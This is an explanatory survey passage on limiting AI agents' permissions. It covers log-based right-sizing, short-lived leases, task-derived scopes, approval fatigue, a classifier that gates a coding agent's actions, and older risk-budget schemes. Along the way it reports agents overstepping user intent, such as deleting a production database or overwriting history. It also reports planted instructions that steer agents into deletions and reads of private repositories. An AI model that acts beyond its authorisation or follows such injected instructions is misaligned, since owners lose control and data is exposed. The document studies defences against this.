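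The newest comparable figure is for workplace applications, not cloud infrastructure. Oso's *Least Privilege Research Report 2026* (2026), produced with the data-security company Cyera, covers 2.4 million workers and 3.6 billion permissions. Over 90 days, workers used 4% of their permissions. Many never opened the application, but even those who took some action in it used only 17%. Both companies sell access or data controls, and Oso acknowledges that the sample consists of organisations that already invest in such tools.

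Oso counts a permission to read documents as fully used once someone has read a single document. By a second measure, workers opened only 9% of the sensitive records they could reach. A tool that removed every unused permission would leave most of those records exposed, because the permission to read them would count as used. Sharma and colleagues found a similar gap in agents' lists of tool names.

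Parkinson and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which 99.8% of 447,000 GitHub workflows were over-privileged. These workflows are automated jobs that run when, for example, someone changes the code in a repository. The figure is based on the workflows' settings rather than the permissions they used. By default, workflows could write to their repository's code, and only about 900 set any permissions of their own. Some of the others may have needed that access.

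Developers have since slowly tightened these settings. In *Revisiting Security Practices for GitHub Actions Workflows*, Huang and Lin compared the same 18,938 workflows from active, popular repositories in December 2022 and September 2024. The share that specified no permissions fell from 84.7% to 74.9%. Only 9.5% set permissions separately for each job, as GitHub recommends.

There is less information about AI agents specifically. Tenable's *The Cloud and AI Velocity Trap*, a summary of the security company's 2026 risk report, reports that 52% of non-human identities have critical excessive permissions, but that category includes all kinds of software. A survey by Teleport, another security vendor, found that 67% of organisations used static credentials for AI systems (InfoQ, 2026). An agent that uses such a credential inherits all its permissions, including those that the previous user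 never used.

### Two errors of the look-back window

A log records only what an account did during the window, so it omits permissions that the account needs but didn't use and includes any that it used but shouldn't have used.

Suppose a company's accounting program reads sales records every day and exports a tax summary on the first day of each quarter. On 10 July, a faulty script makes the program delete a file, which it should never do. The program exported its summary on 1 July and will next export it on 1 October, 92 days later. The table shows how the length of the window affects the export and delete permissions.

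| Look-back window | Days before 1 October on which the export permission looks unused | Days for which the mistake makes the delete permission look needed |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 61 | 30 |
| 60 days | 31 | 60 |
| 90 days | 1 | 90 |
| 180 days | 0 | 180 |

With the common 90-day window, the export permission looks unused only on 30 September, 91 days after the last export. If the owner approves the removal that day, the export fails the next morning. A longer window prevents this, but it also delays the removal of the delete permission and of permissions the program no longer needs. A permission needed only for a yearly job will look unused for about nine months of the year under a 90-day window.

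Google tries to reduce the first error by predicting future needs. If accounts that use permissions A and B usually also use C, its model may keep C for an account that has used only A and B. The model's predictions also depend on which permissions Google's own roles group together and which have similar names. These predictions should prevent some failures, but some will be wrong and leave accounts with unused permissions they don't need.

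### Measuring both errors

Sanders and Yue (2019), in *Mining Least Privilege Attribute Based Access Control Policies*, measured excess and missing permissions together, using 4.7 million events from AWS logs. They generated a policy from one period of the log and tested it on the next. Testing on later events matters because people change jobs and programs change what they do, so a policy that fits a random sample of past calls may not fit future ones.

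They scored each policy with two rates:

needed operations allowed = TP / (TP + FN)

unneeded operations allowed = FP / (FP + TN)

Here TP is the number of operations the policy allowed and the account later used, and FN is the number the account tried to use but the policy denied. FP is the number the policy allowed but the account never used, and TN is the number the policy denied and the account never tried.

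Suppose an account attempts 50 different operations in the second period and the policy allows 48 of them, so the first rate is 96%. The policy also allows 200 of the 10,000 operations that the account never attempts, so the second rate is 2%. Both rates look good even though the account doesn't use 200 of its 248 permissions, or 81%. The rates are useful for comparing policies, but a low second rate doesn't mean that an account holds few unused permissions.

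Sanders and Yue's method, which can use details such as the time and place of a request, produced fewer errors of both kinds than an earlier method based on roles. But they still score permissions by whether they were used, not whether they were needed. Permission to delete counts as correct if the accounting program deletes another file by mistake during the second period, and permission to handle an emergency counts as excess if none occurs in that period. *Mining Attribute-Based Access Control Policies from Logs* (2014) allows for both problems by treating logs as a lower bound on what people are entitled to do, and by accepting that some entries may record uses of permissions nobody should have granted.

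A tool built largely by Amazon researchers narrows existing policies instead of writing new ones. D'Antoni, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Reducing Privilege for Access Control Policies*, start with a policy P and a set R of logged requests. They look for the tightest readable policy P′ that still allows every logged request and allows nothing that P did not:

R ⊆ A(P′) ⊆ A(P),

where A(P) is again the set of calls that P allows. In their example, an instructor gives teaching assistants broad access to a storage area and has them rehearse the term's work. The tool then limits them to downloading files from the autumn folder and uploading to the folder for graded work. It doesn't restrict them to the exact files they opened in the rehearsal, since students will submit files with other names.

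In tests on AWS policies, the narrower versions allowed up to 99% fewer actions but still allowed every request in a held-out set. This is good evidence that trimming can remove many permissions without blocking ordinary work. The tests provide no evidence about mistaken or hostile use, because D'Antoni and colleagues assume that the log contains no malicious requests. They argue that this is reasonable because developers often run applications privately before opening them to users.

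### What carries over to agents

Right-sizing can remove permissions that none of an agent's tasks require. If a programmer only ever asks the coding assistant to summarise issues, three months of logs will contain two kinds of read and no writes, and the programmer can replace the broad token with a narrow one. Organisations that give agents the accounts of existing staff could benefit even more, since most of those permissions were already idle.

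But an agent's needs change with each task, and a 90-day log merges all the tasks into one list. If the agent that summarises emails, books flights and reconciles budgets does each job once in 90 days, the log will show that it used all five permissions, so right-sizing will remove none of them. At best, right-sizing produces the smallest single allowlist that covers everything the agent has done recently.

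The delay is also long compared with an agent's tasks. Suppose the coding assistant uses write access for six minutes and never needs it again. With a weight of 3 for writing, the fix required 3 × 6 = 18 units of authority-time. A 90-day window leaves the permission in place for at least another 129,600 minutes, which adds 388,800 units. An agent that exists for only an afternoon will be gone before either company's tool has enough history to recommend anything.

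A busy agent might complete hundreds of tasks in a week, so counting tasks would give a result sooner than counting days. Parkinson and colleagues would reset an agent's free baseline in this way, with the owner's approval. A developer could also keep a separate log for each type of task, but someone would have to decide which type a new request belongs to.

Agents also make D'Antoni and colleagues' assumption that logs are clean harder to defend. A log of the GitHub attack would have recorded the agent's reads of private repositories as ordinary uses of the programmer's token, and a right-sizing tool would have treated those reads as a reason to keep the access.

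### Use it or lose it

A rule that removes only unused permissions gives holders a reason to use permissions they don't need. Google Cloud describes its recommendations as safe partly because they do not remove access that an account has used before. AWS's *Understanding unused access findings in Security Hub* explains that an unused-access finding closes automatically once the account uses the permission. Under a 90-day window, a holder can therefore keep a permission by making four or five pointless calls a year.

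Google counts a permission as used even when an account only tests whether it has it. If an agent starts each task by checking a long list of permissions, Google will log all of them as used, and the recommender will not suggest removing any. This could happen even if the agent is not trying to keep its access.

A rule that removes whatever goes unused can lead holders to use something valuable just to keep it, as can happen with airport slots. At crowded airports in the European Union, an airline needs a slot to take off or land at a given time. Under the standard rule, it keeps a series of slots for the same season next year only if it uses at least 80% of them. Suppose an airline has one slot a week for 20 weeks, so it has to fly 16 times, but only 10 of the flights would cover their costs. If each of the six extra flights loses €20,000, keeping the series costs €120,000. The airline will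 fly them if next year's slots are worth more than that to it.

When demand collapsed in early 2020, airlines flew nearly empty planes to protect their slots, and the EU suspended its slot-use rule that March. It later brought the rule back with a lower threshold, set at 50% for the winter of 2021–22. Even then, Lufthansa's chief executive, Carsten Spohr, said the group would have to make 18,000 unnecessary flights that winter to keep its slots. The European Commission disputed that the rules forced airlines to fly empty planes, pointing to exemptions. Spohr's number was a forecast from a company that wanted looser rules, so it is weaker evidence than the flights of 2020.

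The comparison is limited because slots are scarce and can be worth millions, while most employees care little about an idle cloud permission. The studies of log-based trimming measured how well past use predicts later use, and did not look for calls made only to keep access. But a pointless call takes almost no effort, so a team might make one for a weak reason, such as remembering the day a missing permission broke its quarterly export. Requiring more uses would not solve the problem, since a script can make ten calls as easily as one.

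A holding cost avoids the incentive to use permissions needlessly, because such use does not lower the charge. The problem would return if the issuer charged only for idle permissions, or if an agent lost its unspent budget at a deadline. Parkinson and colleagues note that the designers of an earlier budget scheme for human users worried that a deadline might lead people to use up their budgets just to avoid losing them.

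## Just-in-time access: granting permissions only when needed

Under just-in-time access, an agent starts each task with few or no permissions, asks for one when a step requires it, and loses it a short time later. Security engineers call the goal zero standing privilege, meaning that no permission stays in force between tasks. Since past use gives an agent no claim to keep a permission, it can't protect one by making pointless calls.

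### The case against standing access

Standing access leaves a credential exposed for much longer than anyone uses it. The coding assistant, for example, kept write access for eight hours to push a six-minute fix. In *The Agent Access Model*, a design published by the network company Cloudflare, Silverlock adds that long-lived keys outlast the short jobs agents use them for. Copies of the keys remain in memory, logs and settings, where an intruder can find and reuse them. Silverlock proposes that each credential expire by the time its task ends.

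Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, argues that an agent cannot misuse a credential it doesn't have, however good it is at evading a monitor. Noyan explains that companies rarely gave employees access task by task because setting it up afresh takes someone's time, so they settled for roles that cover a whole job. An agent's task, however, arrives as text, and software can work out the permissions it needs from that text in well under a second.

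### From request to expiry

Microsoft Entra Privileged Identity Management applies the idea to people, mainly administrators. An active role gives an administrator its permissions all the time, while an eligible role has to be activated before use. For example, someone with an eligible role for managing user accounts who has to reset a colleague's password first requests activation. Depending on the settings, this may require a second proof of identity, a written reason or another person's approval. The service then activates the role for a limited number of hours and switches it off automatically.

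The right to activate a role can be permanent or have an end date. While it lasts, an intruder who takes over the account may be able to activate the role if nobody else has to approve. Activation also grants every permission in the role, even if the administrator only needs to reset one password, because, as Noyan points out, these systems don't derive permissions from the content of the task.

The Model Context Protocol's July 2026 authorisation specification sets out a similar sequence for agents. It uses OAuth, a standard that lets a program use a person's account on another service without learning the password.

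1. The client calls a server without a token. The server refuses and can name the scope it requires, such as `files:read`.
2. The client sends the user to an authorisation server, where the user approves the request in a browser.
3. The authorisation server issues an access token for that one MCP server, and the client attaches it to every call.
4. If a later call needs `files:write`, the server refuses it and names the missing scope. The client requests a wider token and tries again.
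5. Once the token expires, the server rejects it.

An agent can still end up with more permissions than it needs. If the server doesn't name a scope in the first step, the client requests every scope on the server's published list, which is meant to be minimal but may not be. The new token in the fourth step also covers the old scopes. Access may continue after a token expires, because the authorisation server can also issue a refresh token, which the client exchanges for a new access token without asking the user again. *MCP* (2026), by WorkOS, which sells login software, describes an agent that calls a tool to delete a production database. The call succeeds because the user granted the administrator scope three hours earlier and the token is still valid.

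### How long a lease should last

A lease is a grant of permission that ends at a set time unless the holder renews it. If a piece of work needs a permission for D minutes and each lease lasts L minutes, then

requests = ⌈D / L⌉

idle minutes = L × ⌈D / L⌉ − D,

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up to a whole number. Suppose the coding assistant needs write access five times in a day, for 4, 7, 13, 22 and 50 minutes, or 96 minutes in all. The jobs are far enough apart that each lease runs out before the next job starts.

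| Lease length | Requests in the day | Minutes held | Minutes idle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 minutes | 5 | 300 | 204 |
| 30 minutes | 6 | 180 | 84 |
| 15 minutes | 9 | 135 | 39 |
| 7.5 minutes | 14 | 105 | 9 |

Halving the lease from 60 minutes to 30 removes 120 idle minutes and adds only one request, because most of the jobs fit within the shorter lease. The next halving removes 15 idle minutes for each extra request, and the last removes only six for each. The shortest lease may be worthwhile if software checks each request in a fraction of a second, but if a person has to approve them, 14 interruptions a day is a lot to ask to save a few idle minutes.

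The length of a grant should also depend on how much damage the permission could do, how hard it is to revoke early, and what happens if it expires halfway through a change. Silverlock gives the example of an agent that may read three named tables for ten minutes. The agent can renew its credential, but each renewal is checked against the original limits and cannot extend access past the task's maximum lifetime.

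Short leases help most when someone steals a credential and tries to use it later. They do much less against a planted instruction that the agent follows during the task, since copying a salary file takes seconds. Silverlock's design therefore also withdraws permissions when certain events occur, so the ceiling on an agent's permissions takes account of what it has already read. If an agent asks for data from a protected ledger, the system can hold back the answer until it has closed the agent's routes to outside addresses. Those routes stay closed for the rest of the task, so the agent cannot read the ledger and then send the data out.

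### Working out permissions from the task

Someone or something still has to decide which permissions go into the lease. If the lease is too broad, an attacker can do more with it, and if it is too narrow, the agent gets stuck or has to ask again. Surapani and colleagues argue that researchers should measure wrongful refusals, delay and the burden on users, as well as the attacks such systems stop.

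Noyan measured both errors with 600 task descriptions for a fictional company of six departments. Each description came with a list of which of 15 permissions the task required. Noyan trained a small language model, RoBERTa-large, on 500 of the tasks and tested it on the other 100. Noyan compared it with Claude Haiku 4.5, a much larger model, which saw six examples. The last column shows the average total risk of the unneeded permissions per task across all test tasks, with each permission weighted from 1 to 3 by its risk.

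| Model choosing the permissions | Tasks given a permission they didn't need | Tasks denied one they needed | Unneeded risk per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large | 23% | 21% | 0.63 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42% | 11% | 1.12 |

All 15 permissions together have a weight of 31. Limiting each department to its usual role removed 27.9% of that weight, and adding a slightly stricter version of RoBERTa-large raised this to 84.4%. Both figures include permissions that tasks needed, and the combined system denied at least one needed permission in 23% of tasks. Before the test, Noyan had set a standard for real use that required, among other things, that this happen in fewer than 10% of tasks. No setting of either model met the full standard.

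Noyan also tested ceilings, one of which forbids an agent from having both access to uploaded files and the ability to make web requests. When the small model had already narrowed the permissions, the ceilings blocked no further legitimate tasks. When the agent held everything its department's role allowed, they blocked 31% of the data team's tasks, even though none of the blocked tasks needed both permissions. Ceilings therefore disrupt legitimate work much less when agents start with few permissions. However, all the tasks in the test were legitimate, and Noyan acknowledges that an attacker who can alter a task's description can make the model grant too many permissions.

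Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *MiniScope*, use a solver to choose the permissions. The agent submits a plan listing the calls it intends to make. For each scope v, the solver sets x(v) to 1 if it chooses the scope and 0 if it doesn't, and it minimises

Σ cost(v) · x(v)

on condition that at least one chosen scope allows each call. The cost of a scope is the number of operations it allows. Suppose a plan contains two calls. One scope allows the first call and has 3 operations, another allows the second and has 4, and a third allows both and has 5. Choosing the narrowest scope for each call costs 7, so the solver picks the third scope. The user then approves or refuses any permissions the agent doesn't already have, and a checker outside the model blocks calls that go beyond them.

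Zhu and colleagues tested this on invented requests for ten real applications, including Gmail, Slack and Zoom, and also had language models choose the scopes. Three commercial models from 2025 matched the solver in 70–83% of cases, and two open models did so in 20–34%. The commercial models mostly erred by granting too much, while the open models more often left out something the plan needed. The solver also found excess permissions in products already in use. For example, ChatGPT's Gmail connection requested permissions that covered 50 operations, when a set covering 32 would have supported all its features.

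A solver can only minimise permissions for the plan it receives. In one of the paper's examples, an email contains a planted instruction to delete the message after replying. The agent adds the deletion to its plan, the solver correctly works out that this requires full access to the mailbox, and the user has to notice that the request is suspicious. There may also be no single smallest set of permissions, because two sets can both be enough for a task without either containing the other. *MiniScope* chooses between them using the weights in its cost formula, and *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) notes that *MiniScope* does not discuss whether the best answer is unique.

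OAuth scopes are also coarse, since a scope for transfers covers every transfer. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) describes PAuth, a system that authorises only the operations a task implies, limited to details such as the account and the amount. In its tests, PAuth allowed every legitimate task and blocked every hostile call. Surapani and colleagues warn that it can be unclear which operations a request implies, and that a manipulated prompt may include operations the user didn't intend.

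A coding agent could instead write its own permissions. *Do Coding Agents Understand Least-Privilege Authorization?* tests this with AuthBench, a set of 120 command-line tasks. A model reads the instruction, looks at the files on the machine, and writes a policy for which files the agent may read, change or run. People reviewed the correct permissions for each task, and test programs check whether the agent can still do the job under the policy and whether an attack succeeds. According to a summary by PulseAugur, a site that tracks AI papers, leading models often granted too much and also left out crucial permissions. Telling such a model to be more cautious would therefore not supply the missing permissions. In the paper's proposed method, the model drafts a broad policy and then tightens it, which raised success rates and reduced the security risk.

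### Approval fatigue

*MiniScope* and many other systems leave the final decision to the user, who may stop reading the requests. Zhu and colleagues simulated three months of Gmail use and estimated that *MiniScope* would ask for confirmation on 18–60% of requests, depending on how cautious the user was. Users of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, approved 93% of permission prompts, according to the company's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Most of those prompts probably concerned safe commands, so the approval rate alone doesn't show carelessness.

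Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) provides better evidence from a later experiment, in which 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks and saw one prompt for a clearly dangerous command among the others. Only 13.6% refused it, and the refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers had less reason to be careful than most users because they weren't working on their own projects, but that doesn't explain why the rate fell as they saw more prompts. Short leases with human approval could therefore make each approval less reliable.

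Anthropic responded in March 2026 with auto mode, in which a classifier makes most of these decisions. Read-only tools and edits inside the project folder go ahead without a check. For everything else, the classifier, which is a language model, makes a quick yes-or-no judgement that leans towards blocking. If it flags the action, it reviews it again with more reasoning. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its tools. The agent therefore cannot persuade the classifier to allow an action, and instructions planted in a file don't reach the classifier directly.

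Anthropic reported that the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions by its employees' agents. It let through 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data, and 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. With only 52 cases, the true rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. For example, a user's request to "clean up" a pull request does not clearly permit an agent to overwrite the project's history.

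The error rate depends heavily on the requests. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave the agent deliberately ambiguous instructions, and auto mode let through 81% of the unauthorised actions, partly because it doesn't check edits inside the project folder. They stress that this figure is not comparable with Anthropic's 17%. Clearer limits may help. *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026) reports that models judge actions better when given an explicit statement of what the user authorised, which a narrow lease could provide.

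In Anthropic's experiment, the classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that the testers saw. Anthropic sells the product, but the gap between 89% and 13.6% is large enough that automatic checks look like the better option for routine requests. They would also make short leases more practical, because extra requests would no longer interrupt anyone. However, auto mode doesn't shorten any lease, because it checks each action without changing the agent's credentials.

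### Idle time within a lease

Even a well-chosen lease usually lasts longer than the work. With a 15-minute lease, the assistant holds unused write access for 11 minutes after its four-minute fix. This can happen even if the issuer checked every call correctly, because authorising each call and keeping to least privilege over a permission's whole life "are different properties" (*CreepScope*, 2026).

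The assistant could give the access back after four minutes, but like the coordinator in the `shop` example, it has no reason to, because holding access is free. The owner isn't charged for the idle time either, and might have to answer another prompt if the assistant releases access early. Parkinson and colleagues argue that without a cost signal, the system enforces least privilege when the agent acts, but the planner does not take it into account when choosing what to do. They propose combining leases with a budget, so that keeping access uses up budget the agent may need later. An issuer could also reduce idle time by shortening the lease, so a price helps only if the agent knows better than the issuer when it will finish.

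## Earlier schemes that put a price on access

Charging for access is an older idea than AI agents, and it began as a way to let people see more. In 2004, JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government, studied how the military shares secrets. Secrecy News' *JASON Panel Calls for "Radical Change" of Classification System* (2004) describes how people were working around the rules. Images from Predator drones in Iraq, for example, were officially unclassified, and their users protected them with improvised precautions instead. JASON recommended that the government decide how much risk it could accept, such as how many secret documents it could tolerate losing in a year, and then share as much as possible within that limit.

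### Risk tokens for secret documents

JASON proposed using risk tokens to keep the total risk within the limit. One token would cover the risk of letting an average person with a Secret clearance read one document on a screen for one day, and riskier access would require more tokens. The Washington Times (2004) quoted the panel's comparison of "soft access", a single viewing on a secure terminal, with "hard access", a paper copy of the same document. If the paper copy requires more tokens, someone who needs only a quick look has a reason to choose the screen. JASON suggested issuing new tokens each year, and an employee who ran out would have to ask a manager for more.

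The scheme charged for each access, at a price that depended partly on how long the access lasted. This is close to a holding cost, except that the reader has to choose the length in advance. If ten days of access cost ten tokens and the reader finishes on the second day, returning the document saves nothing unless the scheme refunds the other eight tokens. Under a running charge, the reader would stop paying when they returned the document.

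JASON also had a different goal from someone who wants an agent to hold fewer permissions. It wanted the government to take as much risk as it could tolerate, so an unspent token was a missed chance to share something useful. The owner of an AI agent would be glad if it finished a task with most of its budget left. A budget can cap total spending in both cases, but a cap alone gives no reason to stay well below it.

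### Fuzzy multi-level security

JASON did not provide a method for calculating the risk of each access. Cheng, Rohatgi and colleagues (2007), in *Fuzzy Multi-Level Security*, proposed one. In ordinary multi-level security, a person can read a document if their clearance is at least as high as its classification and they belong to the right categories, such as a particular project. Cheng and colleagues pointed out that this amounts to assuming that a cleared reader will never leak the document and that anyone else certainly will. They replaced these two extremes with estimates:

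risk = value of the information × probability of a leak.

The probability has two parts. The first is the chance that the reader gives in to temptation, which depends on an index

T = a^(o − s) / (m − o),

where o is the document's sensitivity, s is the reader's clearance, a is a number above 1, and m is a number above the highest sensitivity the system handles. With a = 10 and m = 5, a level-3 document gives T = 0.5 for a reader cleared to level 3 and T = 5 for one cleared only to level 2. An S-shaped curve turns T into a probability, P₁. The second part, P₂, covers slips of the tongue, and is higher for readers who have less need for the information. The chance of either kind of leak is P₁ + P₂ − P₁P₂.

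Suppose P₁ is 3%, P₂ is 2% and a leak would cause 1,000 units of damage. The combined probability is 4.94%, so the risk is 49.4 units. The organisation sets a soft boundary, below which access is free, and a hard boundary, above which the system refuses access. If these are 10 and 100, the reader can open the document, and the system deducts the 39.4 units above the soft boundary from the reader's line of risk credit. Managers later compare what each employee achieved with the risk they used, and reward those who used it well.

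One of the paper's examples is a hedge fund manager at a brokerage who occasionally needs confidential research on a particular stock. Under fixed rules, the brokerage can give the manager access to all the major stock categories, which exposes most of its secrets, or to none, which makes the job impossible. An allowlist for an agent that does many kinds of work has the same problem. Under fuzzy multi-level security, the manager gets partial membership in every major category and pays to see the details of one stock at a time.

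The scheme therefore charges for use, and the manager pays nothing for partial memberships while they are idle. An intruder who took over the account could use those memberships until the credit ran out.

IBM built the model into System S, a research prototype for analysing large flows of data. Only the human users, whose careers depended on their judgement, had risk budgets. The programs inside System S followed fixed rules meant to stop a buggy or hostile program from passing secrets to people who shouldn't see them.

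### A market in risk

An organisation with a fixed supply of tokens has to decide who gets them, and *Trading in Risk* (Molloy, Cheng and Rohatgi, 2007) proposed letting employees trade them. An employee who asks for a document receives a price in tokens, which is infinite if access is refused. The employee can pay, ask for a less risky form of access, or bid for more tokens in an internal market. The organisation ties bonuses to the results, so employees who expect little benefit from their tokens have a reason to sell them to colleagues who expect more. Each token pays for one access, so this scheme also charges for use.

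Molloy and colleagues tested the market in a simulation. When the organisation gave each employee a fixed number of tokens, employees used only about 15% of the risk it was willing to take. Many had too few tokens for the access they wanted, while others had spare tokens they couldn't pass on. The market used 92–95% as much risk as the best possible allocation. Conventional multi-level security produced greater benefits than the market but also much more harm, and was more likely to leave the organisation worse off overall.

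These results are better evidence about allocation than about behaviour. The simulated employees bid at random, though never knowingly at a loss, and Molloy and colleagues invented the values and leaks because they had no real data. They also left out the categories that would have restricted access under conventional multi-level security. But the problem with fixed allotments could easily affect AI agents. If an owner gives ten agents a small budget each, one may run out mid-task while the other nine have plenty.

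A market also creates new ways to cheat. An employee could buy up tokens to stop colleagues from working, or save them for one very damaging access. Molloy and colleagues proposed raising the price of access for anyone who had accumulated many tokens. This comes closer to a charge for holding, although employees are holding purchasing power rather than permissions. They also proposed having employees predict their trading profits and cutting their pay in proportion to the square of the error. A spy who bought access for an outsider would show unexplained losses and attract attention.

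The paper cites an experiment, unrelated to security, in which Intel and MIT had plant managers and sales representatives trade chip-making capacity. The efficiency of the allocation rose from 86.6% to 99% by the third round. People can evidently learn to use an internal market quickly when they know what the goods are worth to them. Employees would find it harder to judge the value of reducing the chance of a leak.

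### Budgets, rewards and punishments

In *Mitigating Inadvertent Insider Threats with Incentives* (2009), Debin Liu and colleagues studied employees who mean no harm but take careless risks. Each employee received a budget of risk points, earned a reward for finishing the work with points left, and faced a penalty for failing to finish within the budget. Experiments with human subjects supported the idea that such a budget can make people more careful.

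A budget-based access control scheme from 2010 charged employees for requests outside their normal permissions. According to Parkinson and colleagues' summary, the price of each request depended on its risk class and the employee's own risk score, and the budget was renewed periodically. An employee who overspent could expect punishment. Normal permissions were free, however long they went unused.

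In 2011, Liu and colleagues objected that such schemes, including their own, charge the employee for risky access while the organisation gets most of the benefit. A doctor who has to spend points to check an unfamiliar patient's allergies might decide not to look. Their incentive-based access control instead rewarded employees for taking precautions when they used risky access, and did not require an exact price for each risk. Their user studies supported the theory's predictions.

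These experiments are the most direct evidence that charging for risk can change what people do. But the subjects had something to gain or lose, and they decided whether to take a risk, not how long to keep a permission. The results don't show that an agent would respond to a number in its prompt, or that anyone would return access early to save points.

### Budget-aware role-based access control

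*Budget-aware role based access control* (Salim, Reid and colleagues, 2013) presents the most complete of these designs. In role-based access control, people get permissions through roles such as nurse or pharmacist. Salim and colleagues had in mind workplaces like hospitals, where an administrator can't foresee every legitimate need. In an emergency, a nurse may have to open the record of a patient on another ward, which a fixed list of permissions would refuse. The same nurse may also misuse permissions that the role rightly includes, and a fixed list puts no limit on that.

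In the budget-aware version, the role policy guides prices. Each user has a budget for a set period, called a round, and pays from it each time they use a permission. They can still use permissions outside their role, but a multiplier raises the price. The multiplier is infinite if the action would violate separation of duty, a rule that two different people must carry out two parts of a sensitive job. The table gives an example, with invented prices, for a nurse with a budget of 100 units a week.

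| Action | Basic price | Multiplier | Charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open a record on the nurse's own ward | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Open a record on another ward | 2 | 5 | 10 |
| Give final approval to the nurse's own drug order | 4 | infinite | refused |

The nurse can open records on another ward without approval, but no more than ten a week. This limit holds even if the nurse is dishonest or someone has stolen the password. The infinite price sets a hard limit because no budget can cover it.

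Users also pay according to the weight of the role they work in, so someone with a choice of two roles has a reason to use the less powerful one. Salim and colleagues presented this as an indirect way to make least privilege serve the user's own interests. The role-based charge brings the design closer than its predecessors to charging for the permissions users hold. But by Parkinson and colleagues' account, the system charges when a user executes an action or escalates beyond the role, so a user who holds a permission without using it does not keep paying.

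The system flags users for audit when they exhaust their budgets, and faster spending makes an audit more likely, so users have a reason to save. Administrators can adjust a budget that proves too small for someone's ordinary work.

Salim and colleagues worried that the end of each round would weaken this incentive. A nurse with 40 units left on the last evening loses them at midnight, so the nurse gives up nothing by using them to open four records on another ward out of curiosity. The threat of an audit helps only if spending the last 40 units looks suspicious. Letting users carry their savings forward would remove the deadline, but after ten quiet weeks the nurse would have 1,000 units, enough to open 100 records at once. A cap on savings would limit this, but users who reached it would have no reason to economise.

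Weighing the price of each access also takes effort, a concern that Parkinson and colleagues trace to Salim's doctoral thesis, *Approaches to access control under uncertainty*. A nurse who has to think about the price of every record has less attention for patients and may learn to ignore the prices. Prices can also reveal secrets. If one patient's record costs ten times as much as the others, anyone who sees the price will guess that the patient is important.

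The four main schemes treated an empty budget quite differently, although all of them left idle permissions free.

| Scheme | What sets off the charge | What happens when the budget runs out |
|---|---|---|
| JASON's risk tokens | Each access, priced partly by its length | The employee asks a manager for more |
| Fuzzy multi-level security and the risk market | Each access above the soft boundary | In the market version, the employee buys more tokens |
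| Budget-based access control | Each exceptional access | The employee faces punishment |
| Budget-aware roles | Each use and each escalation | The system flags the user for audit |

### Why the schemes did not spread

None of these schemes appears to have entered wide use. The published work consists of proposals, simulations, experiments and the IBM prototype. No study compares the reasons for this limited use, but the schemes share several practical problems.

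The most basic problem is setting the prices. Salim and colleagues saw the need to assign a cost to every task as a barrier. Cheng and colleagues accepted that their probabilities were guesses, but argued that every access policy rests on guesses and that theirs at least stated them openly. Molloy and colleagues added that a limit on the number of tokens holds even if the prices are wrong. However, that limit does not cap the harm if the prices are too low. If a document that should cost 100 tokens costs 1, a budget of 100 tokens buys a hundred such documents instead of one.

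Organisations also have to choose the size of the budget. *Optimal budget allocation in budget-based access control* noted that researchers had mostly studied how to include budgets in access control and had paid little attention to how large they should be. *Risk-based access control systems built on fuzzy inferences* questioned whether a system could estimate risks quickly enough at scale, and warned that a malicious user might do damage before any countermeasure took effect.

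A system that prices access is also harder to audit than an allowlist. Molloy and colleagues acknowledged that in a risk market, anyone with enough tokens can usually open any file. The system limits total risk across all users, but an auditor or regulator often wants to know whether a particular person can open a particular file.

JASON's plan also faced political obstacles. Secrecy News pointed out that the panel had not considered how the existing system served government agencies' interests, or the obstacles to replacing it. An official told The Washington Times that each agency wrote its own guidance on what to classify. A common currency would have required the agencies to agree on a price for leaks of each other's secrets.

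Software agents would ease the burden of decisions, since a planner can check the price before every call without getting tired or annoyed. But agents lack the incentives that bonuses and audits give people, so the October 2026 proposal has the issuer enforce the budget.

### Rent for references

The idea of charging programs for what they hold dates from the 1980s, when it was a way to manage computer memory. In *Incentive Engineering for Computational Resource Management* (1988), Eric Drexler and Mark Miller addressed how to decide when a computer can delete an object that programs have stored. A computer normally keeps an object for as long as some active program has a reference to it, so a program that fails to drop a reference can waste memory indefinitely without being charged.

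Drexler and Miller proposed that the owner of the memory charge each object rent. The object covers this by charging a retainer fee to every other object that holds a reference to it. Suppose a table of exchange rates owes 6 units of rent a minute, and two programs that hold references to it split the cost evenly. Each pays 3 units a minute, whether or not it looks anything up. If one program drops its reference, the other must pay all 6 units to keep the table. If neither pays, the table can't cover its rent and the computer reclaims the space.

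The arrangement also removes objects that refer only to each other. Simple reference counting would keep two such objects forever, because each is held by the other. Under Drexler and Miller's design, the fees they pay each other cancel out, while rent keeps draining their funds. This works even if the memory's owner and the objects' creators don't trust one another.

This is an ongoing charge for holding a reference, and because a reference in a capability system carries permission, it is also a charge for holding permission. But the charge depends on how much memory the object occupies, not on the damage someone could do with it. A reference to a tiny program that approves payments could cost much less than one to a large collection of holiday photographs. The paper also only presents a design for a market among programs, and includes no experiment to show whether programmers would write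 software that manages its rent well.

### The token cost of tool definitions

Most AI agents already incur a small charge for the tools they hold. Language models process text in tokens (short pieces of words, unrelated to JASON's tokens), and their providers usually bill by the token. Okta, which sells access-control software, explains in *Fewer tools, fewer tokens* (2026) that the definition of every tool an MCP server offers goes into the model's prompt on every turn. The organisation pays for that text even if the agent never calls the tool.

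In *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform* (2025), Anthropic gave the example of an agent with 58 tools from five services. The tool definitions took up about 55,000 tokens before the user had typed anything. Over 20 turns, the model would process about 1.1 million tokens of definitions, although providers often discount text that repeats from one turn to the next.

Okta recommends showing each agent only the tools that its user has permission to use. In some of Okta's scenarios, this removed more than 90% of the tools and cut the cost of the tool definitions by about the same proportion. These percentages come from Okta's own model, which uses assumed users and traffic rather than customers' bills.

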